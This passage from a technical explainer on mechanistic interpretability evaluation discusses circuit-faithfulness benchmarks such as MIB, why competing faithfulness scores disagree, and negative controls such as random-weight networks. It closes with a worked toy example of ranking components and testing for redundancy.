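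Yin and colleagues also tried a task with a planted shortcut. They trained a classifier to predict professions from biographies in which profession and gender went together, then tested it on biographies where the two were independent. With Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 69.6% overall but only 4.1% for the worst-served group. They ranked the latents by lasso coefficient, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero, using 55 latents in all. Accuracy rose to 77.5% overall and 50.5% for the worst group, and a probe of the remaining representation predicted gender only 50.7% of the time, where 50% is chance. The selection therefore captured nearly all the gender information that the classifier could use. The result depended partly on the people who chose latents from the list, and it concerns a classifier attached to the language model rather than a mechanism inside it.

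### Recovering edges or reproducing behaviour

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, presented by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, uses both a planted circuit and ordinary language models. For the planted indirect-object circuit, it uses the area under the ROC curve to measure how often true edges rank above other edges. In ordinary models, where nobody knows the true edges, it keeps the top-ranked edges, replaces the rest with values from a different prompt and compares the output with the full model's:

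faithfulness = (circuit's metric − empty circuit's metric) / (full model's metric − empty circuit's metric)

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The benchmark repeats this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and averages the distance from 1. The results for the indirect-object task are:

| Scoring method | True edge ranks above other edge (planted circuit) | Average distance from 1 (GPT-2 small) |
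|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The two columns often disagree. Exact patching produced the circuits closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Information flow routes selects edges by how similar a component's output is to a later component's input. It recovered the planted edges as well as one version of EAP-IG did, but its circuits in GPT-2 small were poor. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly on the planted circuit because it needs so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately. Too few examples would normally pull a result towards 0.5, the expected average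 for random scores, instead of well below it, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A single planted circuit is also a small test, and random scores got 0.44 on it.

A figure like 0.81 may sound better than it is for someone who inspects only the top of the list. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edges are true, and the scores of true and other edges follow normal distributions with the same spread. At 0.81, only about four of the top 20 edges would be true. The other edges would take most of the top places because there are so many of them, even though each has a low chance of ranking that high.

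The benchmark also tests whether SAE latents are good units to select. Researchers choose a set of latents, swap in their values from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as a simple causal model predicts. For the correct answer in easy science questions, latents selected in the best layer of Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted result 89% of the time. The same selection method applied to ordinary activation dimensions reached 99%. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, got better results from some SAEs they trained on the indirect-object task itself. Some of these SAEs could edit names about as well as directions built from known labels, such as the average activation when the correct name is "Mary" minus the overall average. Training on the task may explain the difference, since the benchmark's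 SAEs came from public collections, but it requires knowing the task in advance.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. Together with two changes to how the team selected the remaining edges, this lowered the distance for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task from 0.03 to 0.02. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.45, versus 0.13 for the better of the two EAP-IG versions. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and obtained circuits that performed the task more strongly. None of the entries has a result on the planted circuit, so the competition doesn't show whether they found more of the right edges.

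*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports more recent results on 12 combinations of models and tasks. Its method, JuntaLearner, accounts for interactions between components and beat exact patching of single components on one summary of faithfulness, which supports testing components together. A competing method, MAttr, scored higher on a measure that rewards strong performance, but mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's output. A circuit that outperforms the full model has probably left out components that work against the answer. On closeness to the full model, where a perfect total is 12, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0.

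The worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some components of known circuits with outside ones, keeping the circuits the same size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts, and by how often its answers matched the model's on 100 others. The two scores differed on which circuit was better in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on four language-model tasks, and in 0.7% to 16.3% on ten InterpBench models. For circuits that automatic methods had found in the language models, the scores differed in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

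Some of these disagreements are trivial. Each of the 100 test prompts had three sources of replacement activations, so changing one answer shifts the second score by 0.33 percentage points, and some average gaps were no larger than that. But 333 of the disagreements on edited language-model circuits had gaps of at least 5 points. The disagreement rate also depended heavily on the choice of replacement. On the greater-than task, using zeros instead of activations from other prompts raised it from 4.4% to 53.4%. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent disagreements and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the model's original signals, so the replaced activations were at least partly responsible. Their second score also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it provides a fixed reference for behaviour but doesn't directly measure the true mechanism.

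### Negative controls

Some components will rank at the top even if every score is noise. If 2 million scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the 100th highest would still be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. A high score therefore means little without a comparison to what chance would produce.

For attribution differences, such a control would take little compute because it needs no new runs of the model. A researcher could randomly swap the labels "misaligned" and "aligned" within each pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's score, and rank the latents again. Repeating this many times shows how high the top scores get when the labels carry no information. Comparing steering effects with those of random latents instead tests whether the direction matters at all.

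A broader control applies the whole procedure to a network with random weights. If a method finds equally convincing components in an untrained network, its results on the trained one aren't evidence of anything the model learned. This problem is nicknamed "dead salmon", after a brain-imaging demonstration in which an analysis without correction for multiple testing found apparent activity in a dead fish. The control is especially useful for sparse probes, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the words in a text, and a probe may predict a label from that information. It is less informative for steering, because an untrained network doesn't produce coherent answers to grade.

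The simplest test of a circuit is to compare it with random circuits of the same size. A circuit that is no better than random has only a 1% chance of outperforming every one of 99 random circuits. This test is easy to pass, because most random selections of edges don't reproduce the behaviour. Stricter tests check whether the circuit is sufficient on its own, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary.

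In the running example, no circuit passes all three tests. The circuit {a, c} is sufficient and has no spare parts, but removing it leaves b, which still produces 1. The circuit {a, b, c} is sufficient and removing it leaves nothing that produces 1, but removing either a or b alone doesn't change the output. Makou and colleagues, citing Shi and colleagues (2024) and others, report that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Redundancy may be one reason. Failing one of these tests doesn't necessarily mean that the listed components are irrelevant.

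### Checking a shortlist on the running example

Suppose a researcher studies the extended example, y = min(1, a + b + d) + 0.4c with d at 0. The researcher scores each component by restoring it to an otherwise ablated model. The measurements vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, so averages over 100 prompts have a standard error of 0.05. The scores are 1.03 for a, 0.98 for b and 0.41 for c. Component d scores 0 because its normal value equals its baseline.

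Resampling the prompts shows which parts of this order are reliable. Component a scores 0.05 higher than b, but the standard error of that difference is 0.07, so b ranks above a in about a quarter of the resamples. The difference is only about 0.7 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 needed to separate them, so we treat them as tied. Component c is about eight standard errors below b and almost never swaps places with it.

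The researcher then looks for redundancy by ablating pairs from the intact model. Leaving out the measurement noise, the results are:

| Components removed | Fall in output | Sum of the separate falls |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a and c | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b and c | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only a and b do more damage together than separately, so they belong in one group. Adding d to any of these pairs changes nothing. The shortlist then has two entries:

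| Rank | Entry | Fall when the whole entry is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b, tied, either one sufficient | 1 |
| 2 | c | 0.4 |

Finally, the researcher removes everything on the shortlist at once to see whether any of the behaviour is left. Here the output falls to 0, so the shortlist isn't missing any active components. If the researcher had listed a and b, the two components with the highest individual scores, an output of 0.4 would have remained, and the researcher would have known the list was incomplete. A list of a and c would have left an output of 1.
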